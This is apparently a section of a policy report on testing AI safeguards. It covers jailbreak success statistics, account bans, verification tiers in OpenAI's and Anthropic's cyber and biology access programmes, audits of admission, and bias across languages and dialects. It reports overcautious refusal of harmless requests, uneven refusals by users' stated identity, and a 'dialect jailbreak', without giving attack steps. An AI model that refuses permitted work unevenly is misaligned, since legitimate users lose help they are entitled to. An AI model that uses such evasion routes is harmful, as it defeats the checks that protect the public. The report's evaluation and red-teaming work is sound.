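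No attack succeeded on all eight questions, so the time needed for one could not be measured directly. If successes came at a constant rate per hour of work, 1,736 hours without one would imply, with 95% confidence, that a successful attack takes at least 580 hours on average. A constant rate is doubtful, because testers get better with practice and developers fix the weaknesses that testers find.

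Rewards give a rough idea of the cost in money. One $35,000 prize, spread over all 1,736 hours, would pay about $20 an hour. Many skilled security researchers can earn more than that elsewhere, so an unclaimed prize is not strong evidence that a well-funded attacker would fail. Automation could also lower the cost. In February 2026 the Institute published an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Human hours alone don't measure the effort such a method takes, so testers should also report the number of queries and the computing time.

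### Do bans make repeated attempts too expensive?

Developers can reasonably argue that a real attacker can't make 1,000 attempts undisturbed. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that are flagged too often, and it also looks for misuse after the fact. If a jailbreak succeeds on 0.3% of attempts and the developer bans each account after 20 attempts, an attacker will need about 17 accounts on average. How much of an obstacle that is depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

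Anthropic's bounty offers some support for this. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts by users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. The 198,000 attempts must therefore have included at least 9,900 refusals, and only one attempt was a high-risk success. Outside a bounty, those refusals would have given a developer many chances to notice the attempts.

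OpenAI makes a related argument about cyberattacks. Serious help with an attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and the company argues that if each one needs its own jailbreak, the effort an attack takes rises exponentially. This holds only if failures have lasting consequences, such as a ban. Suppose an attack takes 100 exchanges and each attempt to get past the gate works 90% of the time. The chance of getting through all 100 without a failure is about 1 in 38,000. But an attacker who can retry after each failure needs only about 111 attempts, including 11 failures. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on how quickly and reliably it bans people.

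Bans are less useful against a finished universal jailbreak. They can stop people who are still searching for one, but someone who buys the technique or reads about it online doesn't have to search. A jailbreak that works well sets off few flags, so the developer has to rely on later monitoring to detect it. That monitoring may interrupt a cyberattack that takes days, but it would come too late if a single answer gave someone the missing step for a biological weapon. OpenAI, however, expects that such an attacker would also need repeated help.

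Strict bans also affect legitimate users. A penetration tester whose work often sets off the classifier could collect 11 flags in an ordinary week, but a developer that allows that many flags also gives attackers more attempts. A developer could measure how much protection bans add by running a red-team test in which testers lose their accounts under the normal rules, and reporting how many accounts they used before their first success. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a figure.

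## How are users verified, and how can the verification be tested?

A ban does little to stop an attacker who can open another account under an invented name. Verification makes this harder, and it lets a developer give vetted users capabilities withheld from everyone else. But a verification programme sorts applicants much as a classifier sorts requests, so it can also wrongly admit or reject people.

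### Four things a check might establish

A developer may want to know who an applicant is, where she works, whether she is authorised to do a particular task, and whether she intends harm, each of which requires different evidence.

| Question | Evidence a developer can ask for | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who is she? | Photo ID, live selfie | Whether someone else will use the account later |
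| Where does she work? | Company email address, business registration | Whether her employer has approved this work |
| Is she authorised for this task? | Contract, confirmation from the system's owner | Whether today's target is the one in the contract |
| Does she intend harm? | Past work, conduct on the account | What she will do next |

None of this evidence shows intent directly. A penetration tester with a genuine passport, a real employer and a signed contract could still sell what she finds. A good record makes this less likely, but a patient attacker can build one, and a list of published vulnerabilities mainly shows skill.

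The form for OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A university may authorise a researcher to apply without having approved the experiment she plans, so authority to apply does not show that the task itself is authorised.

Verification can be useful even if it never detects a bad intention. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that identity checks and usage records make an identifiable person accountable and give someone a way to intervene. The paper offers no test data. The benefit also depends on the attacker, because someone with a stolen identity or a foreign government's protection has much less reason to fear being identified than someone who could lose a career or go to prison.

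### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot based on identity and trust. Two months later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up, including JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Well-known members like these barely test a verification process because their identities are not in doubt, whereas small firms and individuals are harder to check.

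The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models at the time.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, turn on stricter login settings, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for organisations. They fill in a form and complete a business check through Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI then checks their eligibility and suitability itself.

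The tiers unlock different things on different models, according to OpenAI's rules at the end of November.

| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
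| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with a separate approval |

An independent researcher who passes every check for Blue therefore still faces the standard safeguards on Astra. Red members can do authorised penetration testing and exploit development, but some safeguards remain. OpenAI forbids work on systems without the owner's permission, and members may not pass their access on to customers.

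After approval, the looser safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them. In the Codex app, the user must also switch them on. A tester who skips either step will measure the ordinary gate and conclude that approval made no difference.

Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no record of a customer's traffic. Organisations have to arrange that separately. Individuals can lose their approval if they turn off the stricter login settings or no longer have a qualifying key, and OpenAI then requires them to verify their identity again.

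### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, which replaced the programme's single level on 6 October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
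| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also accreditation, a track record or proof of a security programme | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

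The engineer who wants a working exploit for her own company's software cannot get approval as an individual, because exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier and her company would have to apply. The company would need to prove that it runs a security programme, name its testing team, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also need to provide professional certificates, public evidence of the team's work or a redacted test report. Because the confirmation is only a promise about future tests, Anthropic still won't know whether anyone approved a particular test.

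Some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, are off limits in every tier. Anthropic also warns approved users that its classifiers will sometimes block work their tier allows. A developer should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for verified users.

Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, unless an organisation already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. It may narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations of its policies, and it may remove an organisation that uses the programme to serve customers without separate approval. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed reasons for rejecting an organisation, including doubts about its identity and a risk that it will pass the capabilities on. It called for extra caution about military and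 police customers.

### Access for biologists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is the biology counterpart to its cyber programme. In August 2026 Anthropic was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life sciences professionals, and had enrolled the first participants. A professor who proved that she led a university laboratory could get free or discounted Claude subscriptions for her group, but Fable still blocked professional biology work. Approval in the cyber programme does not lift the biology safeguards either.

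OpenAI's earlier scheme, described in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was for selected institutions with service agreements with the company. OpenAI assessed their biosafety and security controls, among other things. Good controls make it less likely that a dangerous answer will leak or that an experiment will go wrong. They provide less evidence about the intentions of a researcher authorised to work under them.

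### The nationality order of June 2026

A developer can enforce a rule about its users only if it has collected the relevant facts about them. When the government ordered Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no quick way to check nationality. According to Anthropic, the order took effect immediately and included foreign nationals inside the United States, so the company could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. The suspension blocked all foreign nationals, but it also blocked every American, a false positive rate of 100%.

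Mythos returned first, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the order. Mythos had few customers and Anthropic knew who they were, whereas Fable was open to the public. But an American organisation can employ foreign nationals, so a list of approved organisations doesn't establish whether each user is a foreign national, which was the concern of the order.

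Anthropic's current checks would help only partly with a similar order. Individuals in the cyber programme can prove their identity with a passport, which shows nationality, or a driving licence, which usually doesn't. For organisations, Anthropic asks for details of the business and the person applying, and administrators then add the other users. Most Fable users haven't joined any programme. To avoid another general suspension, Anthropic would have to record every user's nationality in advance, which would mean collecting a lot of sensitive data even though there may never be another such order.

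### Sending in false applications

The most direct way to test admission is to submit false applications and count how many the developer approves. It is useful to falsify only one fact in each application, so that testers can tell which check led to a rejection. One application might combine a real identity with an invented employer. Another might use a real security firm's name with a lookalike web address, and a third might come from a real employee whose company never agreed to the work.

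Testers should also include honest applicants with few records, such as a new firm with two employees, because a programme that rejected everyone would pass a test made up entirely of fraudulent applicants.

The reviewers must not know which applications are tests, and the developer should block any approved test account from using the restricted models. Testers also need legal protection and the cooperation of the identity-checking company, because using a forged passport is a crime in most countries.

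If a developer rejects 100 out of 100 false applications, the 95% upper limit on its approval rate for such applications is about 3%, by the same calculation as for failed jailbreaks. If the 100 include 20 applications for each of five kinds of fraud, the limit for any one kind is about 14%. Fraudsters can also reapply, which Anthropic allows seven days after a rejection. At a 3% approval rate, a fraudster who applied every week for a year would have about an 80% chance of being approved at least once, if the outcomes were independent.

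A weak document will probably fail for the same reason each time it is submitted, but a fraudster may learn from the failures what to change. OpenAI's support staff cannot give details of the checks behind a failed verification, which makes it harder for fraudsters to learn but also leaves honest applicants without an explanation.

Testers should pay particular attention to the easiest way for a fraudster to get approved. An established testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with any one of several proofs, from a formal accreditation to a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. If fraudsters succeeded 0.1% of the time with a false accreditation and 5% of the time with a misleading CVE credit, they would choose the credit. Averaging these success rates by how often honest firms submit each proof would then greatly understate the risk.

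Smaller firms can submit several weaker pieces of evidence together, including certificates for two testers and a redacted contract or report. A reviewer may struggle to confirm a document if the client's name is blacked out. Anthropic asks applicants for links it can check independently, such as entries in a public registry, and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Requiring such links should stop the crudest forgeries.

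Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the results of such a test. But OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its verification of individual Blue users, which it called its own error. By late November 2026 it had corrected the fault, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It did not say how many accounts were affected, or make clear whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification or had only left some checks incomplete.

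### What happened when testers ordered DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, and outsiders have tested them. These companies compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and many also check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In 2006 James Randerson, a journalist at the Guardian, ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA. He gave an invented company name, a mobile phone number and a free email address, and the supplier sent the DNA to a flat in north London.

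Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported a much larger test in 2024. With the FBI's knowledge, they ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. A careful check might have discovered that the customer was an organisation that did no laboratory work. However, the researchers also disguised the sequences, so the result does not measure customer checks alone. If a company looks closely at a customer only after a sequence raises an alarm, a disguise that prevents the alarm also prevents the closer customer check.

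An AI gate could fail in the same way if reviewers look into an account only after a classifier flags its traffic. Testers should therefore try false customers with openly high-risk requests, genuine customers with disguised requests, and false customers with disguised requests. The DNA test also shows the value of testing a whole industry. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, so an attacker needs only one company to make a mistake.

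### Checking accounts after admission

Verification will miss some false applicants, and some honest users will later lose their jobs or have their passwords stolen. A developer can estimate how many such accounts there are by auditing a random sample of approved accounts. An auditor might call the employer on a number obtained independently of the applicant, ask a client whether it authorised a test, and compare the account's requests with the work described in the application.

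Suppose that 20 of 2,000 approved organisations are fraudulent. An audit of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and an audit of about 280 would raise the chance to 95%. The auditor must also recognise the fraud. If she checks only accounts that a classifier has flagged, she will miss frauds whose requests look like ordinary security work.

Auditors also need records of what customers did. The developer may have none for a customer with zero data retention, even if it can confirm who the customer is. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, Anthropic currently offers the cyber programme only to organisations with a retention exemption, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety flags. An audit of use there would have to rely on the customer's own logs. Anthropic plans a system that lets eligible organisations store the data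 in cloud infrastructure they control, which could make such audits easier if the auditor can get access.

Stolen accounts need a different test. OpenAI's individual members must have a physical key whose secret code nobody can copy to another device, so a remote thief cannot log in with a password alone. But a member could lend the key to a colleague, so it does not prove that the person holding it is the one who passed the identity check.

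Software often logs in with an API key, a string of characters that anyone who obtains it can use. For Defense Access, Anthropic allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will allow no API keys. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment has an average of three and a half days to use it. The expiry limits the damage, but a thief could still obtain exploit code before the key expires.

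The risk of a compromised account also grows with the number of users. If each of 75 approved users has a 0.5% chance of losing control of their account in a year, the organisation has about a 31% chance of at least one such loss. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work.

To test whether it can detect account takeovers, a developer can ask a customer to let a tester take over one of its accounts. The tester logs in from a new device and makes the sort of requests an intruder would, and the developer counts how many restricted answers the tester receives before someone cuts off access. The developer should also run the same detection rules on honest users who travel or replace their laptops, because a rule that catches intruders may also suspend them.

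Repeat checks can show whether facts verified at approval are still true. A developer can recheck a sample of accounts six months after approval and report how many users have changed employer, how many contracts have ended and how many certificates have lapsed. OpenAI required existing individual members to meet its new login rules by 1 October 2026 or lose access. This rechecked account security, but having a new security key doesn't show that a member still has the same job.

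### The applicants nobody observes

All these audits cover only people whom the developer admitted, so the developer never sees what the people it rejected would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) analyses this difficulty using the example of bail. A court can observe whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have done so, which means the judge's decisions determine which outcomes can be measured.

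Suppose that a verification programme admits 800 of 1,000 applicants and, over the next year, finds all 4 misusers among those admitted. The developer still can't tell from its records how many legitimate applicants the programme wrongly rejected. The number could be anywhere from zero, if all 200 rejected applicants were malicious, to 200 of 996 legitimate applicants (20%), if none were.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution that uses differences between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, researchers can start with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and calculate how much crime a stricter rule would have prevented. A developer could assign applications to its reviewers at random and compare them in the same way. But serious misuse is probably so rare that the comparison would include few cases of it, and the developer would learn nothing about applicants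 whom every reviewer rejects.

The developer could instead admit some of the rejected applicants and watch them closely. If it admitted a random 50 of the 200 and 2 turned out to be malicious, its best estimate would be 8 malicious applicants among the 200, with a 95% range from 2 to about 25. At least about 175 of the rejections would then have been mistakes. However, the developer would have given two malicious people access, and other malicious applicants might have behaved well because they knew someone was watching.

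Such a trial may be acceptable for Defense Access. The developer could limit it to borderline cases, exclude anyone with signs of fraud, keep full records and have a person review risky requests before the model answers. The results would then apply only to borderline applicants, but a better rule would help most in those cases. The trial is much harder to justify for Specialized Access or dangerous biology, because a single answer could cause harm that banning the user later would not undo.

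A safer method for those tiers is to investigate a random sample of rejected applicants more thoroughly without giving them access to a dangerous capability. An investigator could interview the applicant, call the employer and contact the owner of the systems. This would expose wrongful rejections caused by a missing document or an obscure employer, but it could not show what an applicant would do once admitted.

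Anthropic's tiers also provide some of the missing evidence. An applicant for Red Team Access who qualifies for Defense Access receives that lower tier while the review continues, and can keep it if Anthropic rejects the rest of the application. Anthropic can therefore observe some of the applicants it denied access to exploit development. Their conduct while analysing malware only roughly indicates what they would do with stronger tools, because an attacker who wants those tools has good reason to behave well until he gets them.

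## Does a gate treat different groups of users equally?

A verification programme that requires a passport and an employer will reject honest people who lack either. A classifier can also treat groups unequally, such as by blocking harmless questions in Hindi more often than the same questions in English. An overall false positive rate doesn't reveal either problem. To find them, a tester has to measure the gate's mistakes separately for each group and decide what equal treatment would mean.

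### Three tests that conflict

Researchers commonly use three tests of equal treatment:

- **Equal false positive rates.** Legitimate users in every group have the same chance of a wrongful stop.
- **Equal miss rates.** Malicious users in every group have the same chance of getting through.
- **Equal precision.** A flag is equally likely to be right whichever group the user belongs to.

A gate usually can't pass all three tests. In this invented example, two groups have 100,000 users each. In both groups, the gate catches 90% of malicious users and wrongly stops 1% of legitimate users.

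| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Malicious users caught | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Legitimate users stopped | 990 of 99,000 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |

The gate passes the first two tests and fails the third, only because misuse is rarer in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects the quantities, with π again standing for the base rate:

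FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different shares of malicious users (π), their false positive rates must differ. To raise precision in group B to 48% and still catch 90% of its malicious users, the developer would have to cut the group's false positive rate to about 0.1%. The gate would then stop legitimate members of group A ten times as often as legitimate members of group B, because group A has a larger share of malicious users.

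Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker replied that its precision was the same for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups in the data reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

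*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for risk scores. A score can meet all three of the paper's fairness conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can approximately meet all three only if one of those cases approximately holds. The proof applies to any method of scoring people, including human judgement, so replacing the classifier with reviewers doesn't remove the conflict.

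For a legitimate user whom the gate wrongly refuses, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures whether the gate stops legitimate people in her group more often than those in other groups. Precision is more useful to a reviewer who has to decide what to do about a flagged account. If the developer suspends every flagged user, 92% of the suspensions in group B are mistakes, compared with 52% in group A. That is a good reason not to suspend people after one flag, but a legitimate user's chance of suspension is still 1% in both groups.

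A developer should publish the rate at which its gate stops legitimate users in each group, as well as the difference between groups. The difference alone is not enough, because the developer could eliminate it by stopping more legitimate users in the group it had treated better.

Miss rates need a different standard because an attacker, unlike an honest user who knows only Thai, can choose to write in whichever language the classifier handles worst. The highest miss rate in any language therefore matters more than the average.

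### Dialect and stated identity

Much of the early evidence comes from hate speech classifiers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that these classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. They had learned this bias from the people who labelled the training data. Similar bias can enter language models through reward models, which developers use in training to score possible answers by how much people would like them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English than on matching texts in mainstream English.

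Models can also respond to what users say about themselves. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, most of them after a short self-introduction. The model refused requests for restricted information more often when the user seemed to be young, female or Asian American. The refusal rate was also higher for users who supported the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that Claude withheld information more often from users with less education.

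These models are out of date, but a gate built today could have the same weakness. Anthropic's classifiers check stored memory as well as the current message, so something a user said about herself months ago could affect the score.

Newer results are hard to interpret. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested how Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, responded to about 2,200 sentence openings taken from Wikipedia. Changing "White" to "Black" in a one-line self-description raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points. Removing the self-description and writing the instruction in African American English brought the estimated refusal rate close to zero, which the paper calls a "dialect jailbreak".

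Their raw counts suggest a simpler explanation. The model evaded 630 of the prompts from the self-described Black user. Without a self-description, it evaded 116 prompts in African American English and 95 in standard English. The dialect came with slightly more evasions than standard English, so removing the self-description accounts for the whole fall. About 98% of the refusals in the study were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were explicit, so the 7.5-point difference may have little to do with safeguards. It is still worrying because only one word changed.

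A gate can also respond differently depending on which group a request mentions, regardless of who sends it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open models, reports that the models often refused harmless prompts that mentioned prominent racial and religious groups, while failing to block attacks on disabled people.

### Languages

The differences between languages can be much larger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI on its own open classifier, gives these error rates for the smaller of two versions. The classifier imitates the design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers but covers general harms, and no frontier developer is known to use it.

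| Language group | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

Astroware compares these figures with an English false positive rate of 4.3%, which comes from different tests and makes every other language look worse than it should. Most groups had a false positive rate similar to or lower than the English rate in the table. The last two had far higher rates of both false positives and false negatives, so changing the threshold would not fix both. A version of the classifier five times larger still wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless prompts in each of these two groups.

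The two bad results may each come from a single language. Astroware's overall average (23.9%) matches the average of the group results when each group is weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set covering 17 languages. Hindi is the only Indic language in that set, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one.

Astroware's own figures don't support its explanation that the training data had too few harmful examples in these languages. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic data but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the classifier did much better. The company's account of an earlier failure is more convincing. It had translated only its harmful English examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the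 harmless examples too reduced the problem.

Other classifiers err in different directions. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages, with about 2,000 prompts in each. Native speakers labelled the prompts and checked the translations. Meta's Llama Guard and another open classifier, WildGuard, tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other specialised classifiers tended to flag harmless ones. Commercial models such as those from OpenAI and Google made far fewer mistakes of both kinds on the same task. Frontier developers' gates therefore plausibly do better than the open classifiers, but they often rely on small classifiers that need little compute for the first check.

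The language in which safeguards are weakest varies by model, and it is sometimes English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 model configurations. Twenty-two of the configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The study measured the models' own refusals, so the pattern may differ for a separate classifier. A developer therefore has to test a gate in each language rather than assume which ones it handles worst.

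The harm from a false positive also depends on language. Azime and colleagues had a language model score the linguistic quality of answers from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99 in English and 86 in the African languages. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 74 and 8. If a gate falls back to a weaker model, an English speaker may hardly notice, while someone writing in Amharic may get an answer that makes no sense. The loss with Fable is probably smaller because Opus 4.8 is far stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, but a tester should measure the quality of fallback answers in each language.

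Poor answers can also mislead testers. Azime and colleagues found many cases in which a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was garbled or incomplete. A tester who counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal will conclude that the safeguards work in that language, but a better model might understand the same request and answer it.

### Identity checks

Identity checks also make more mistakes with some groups of users than with others. An applicant may have no passport or driving licence, or the checking company's software may not recognise the one she has. Her name may not match across two documents because the issuing offices transliterated it differently.

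The developer should count these failures from the start of the application. In an invented example, 98% of honest applicants in one country and 80% in another have a document that the software accepts. The face match then wrongly rejects 1% of the remaining applicants in the first country and 3% in the second. Overall, the check rejects about 3% of honest applicants in the first country and 22% in the second. A developer that measured only face matching would report failure rates of 1% and 3%, and would miss most of the honest applicants whom the check rejected.

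Face-matching software can fail to match an honest applicant's selfie with her own photo, or it can match a selfie with somebody else's photo, which is called a false match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested many algorithms in 2019 and found much larger differences between groups in false matches than in failed matches. Many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

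A false match is a miss, because it lets an impostor in. People whose documents a thief can use more easily are most exposed, and they may later find that someone has misused an account in their name. If the developer makes the match stricter to prevent this, the software will reject more honest applicants. Algorithms have changed since 2019 and vary widely, so a developer needs results for the version its supplier uses, tested on photos like those its applicants send.

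Other requirements cost money. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, which a professional can easily afford but a student in a poor country may not be able to.

### Should an employer or a nationality decide?

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve exploit development for approved organisations. This excludes independent researchers and students who have no employer to apply for them, and it favours large firms over small ones with few public records.

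The security argument for favouring organisations over individuals is that an organisation can supervise its staff, keep logs and answer questions after an incident, and has a business to lose. A developer that can carefully check only a few hundred applicants may protect more systems by admitting a bank's security team than by admitting the same number of individuals.

The argument is weaker against patient criminals, who can register a company, while an honest student can't get a job just to pass the check. Independent researchers do useful security work, and Anthropic relies on them when it offers bounties for breaking its classifiers. A developer could admit some of them under conditions that provide the same protection, such as a sponsor who confirms the work or a test system isolated from outside networks.

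Nationality is a cruder criterion. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the US government cited "national security concerns" when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Such a rule has some logic, since foreign governments run some of the most capable hacking groups and can order people under their control to help. American courts may also be unable to reach a foreign user who misuses a model.

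Security professionals objected within two days. In an open letter, they argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders without good reason. They also argued, as Anthropic did, that other models could already find insecure code. Poireault counted 54 signatories on 15 June. A day later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported more than a hundred. Many signatories work for companies that use or sell such tools, so they had a commercial interest as well as expertise.

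Much of their criticism was about everyone losing the models, but Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, addressed the nationality rule. She told Bloomberg Government that security companies depend on engineers and researchers who aren't US citizens, and that a broad restriction could split teams, slow patching and push people into less transparent workarounds. If a team's only expert on some piece of software is Indian, the rule also leaves the American company that employs her less protected.

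In a hypothetical example, a model has 600,000 foreign users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is malicious, and 400,000 American users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is malicious. A ban on foreigners would exclude 60 of the 64 malicious users, but also 599,940 legitimate ones. The false positive rates would be as unequal as possible, at 100% for foreigners and zero for Americans.

The ban would be justified only if admitting one malicious user were about 10,000 times as bad as excluding one legitimate user. Someone worried about a biological attack might accept that ratio. But many of the 60 malicious users would try to get in through an American's account, while most of the legitimate users would lose access, so the benefit would be smaller. The developer should also compare the ban with checking users individually, which might exclude many of the same attackers and far fewer legitimate users.

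Nationality rules are easier to defend for a small number of extremely dangerous capabilities. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that access to Mythos shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet, but that a time for restrictions may come. Even then, a rule based on where an organisation is and who controls it would address much of the concern about foreign governments without splitting every international team by nationality.

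### Testing with paired requests

An auditor can test a gate for bias by sending two requests that differ only in dialect, language or the user's stated affiliation. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) calls this counterfactual evaluation, which uses very small changes to isolate a cause.

Only the pairs with different outcomes are evidence of unequal treatment. In a hypothetical audit of 2,000 harmless requests, each written in both a dialect and standard English, the gate stops both versions of 60 requests, only the dialect version of 30, and only the standard version of 10. The false positive rates are 4.5% for the dialect and 3.5% for standard English. If dialect made no difference, the 40 mismatched pairs would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in about one in 450 audits.

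The auditor should choose requests near the threshold, because a request that the gate always or never stops can't show a difference between groups. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for at least one but not all of 22 trial users. This makes bias easier to detect but exaggerates how much of it an ordinary user would encounter.

The audit also needs several versions of each identity. Li and colleagues generated two sets of self-introductions for Black users and two for white users, and found that refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the two sets within each group. An auditor who used one set for each group could mistake a quirk of wording for racial bias. Haq and Saldías represented each dialect with a single instruction, which they had partly drafted with a language model. Native speakers writing in their own words would provide a better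 test.

When comparing languages, a bad translation can make a harmless request look dangerous or a dangerous one look harmless. Automated translation checks may not help. Astroware used a language model to check 30 translations of harmful prompts into Amharic, and the model rejected 29, although manual review and a separate automated check found them accurate.

Testing whether a gate treats users differently by affiliation requires two kinds of paired requests. In the first, two otherwise identical messages say "I work at a hospital" and "I work for myself". The gate should treat them almost identically, because anyone can type either sentence. In the second, the auditor sends the same request from a verified hospital account and a verified individual's account. The developer may intend a difference here, so the auditor can compare any difference with the developer's stated rules. The developer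 has to exempt the test accounts from its limits on flagged requests, or earlier flags will affect later results.

### Measuring rates in real traffic

Paired requests show whether the gate treats the same request differently for different groups. But groups ask for different things, so the auditor also needs labelled traffic from each group to measure how often the gate stops them in practice.

The samples have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

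n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

legitimate requests per group. If the gate wrongly stops 0.05% of one group's requests and 0.10% of another's, n is about 47,000. The auditor would expect to find around 24 wrongful stops in the first group and 47 in the second. Several requests from each user would raise the number needed, as in any traffic sample. By contrast, fewer than 20 harmless prompts per language would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between English and the Indic group in Astroware's table.

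False positive rates may differ between groups because their members do different work. Suppose that a gate wrongly stops 5% of security requests and 0.01% of all others, whoever sends them. If security work makes up 10% of one group's requests and 2% of another's, their overall false positive rates will be about 0.51% and 0.11%. Comparing the groups on security requests alone would show that the gate treats them alike. The gate still burdens the first group more, but the remedy is a better classifier for security work.

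Biased labels can hide a gate's bias. If the person or model labelling the traffic also tends to treat a dialect as threatening, some harmless requests will be labelled "dangerous". The audit will then count the gate's mistakes on those requests as correct stops and underestimate its bias. Sap and colleagues found that people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African American English. An auditor should therefore ask people who know the dialect or language to label part of the sample, and compare their labels with the others.

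Real traffic is much less useful for comparing miss rates, because each group will have very few known attacks. The auditor can instead have experts translate the same dangerous requests into each language and compare how many get through. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, scores classifiers on both recall and false positive rate, so a classifier can't do well just by flagging everything in a language.

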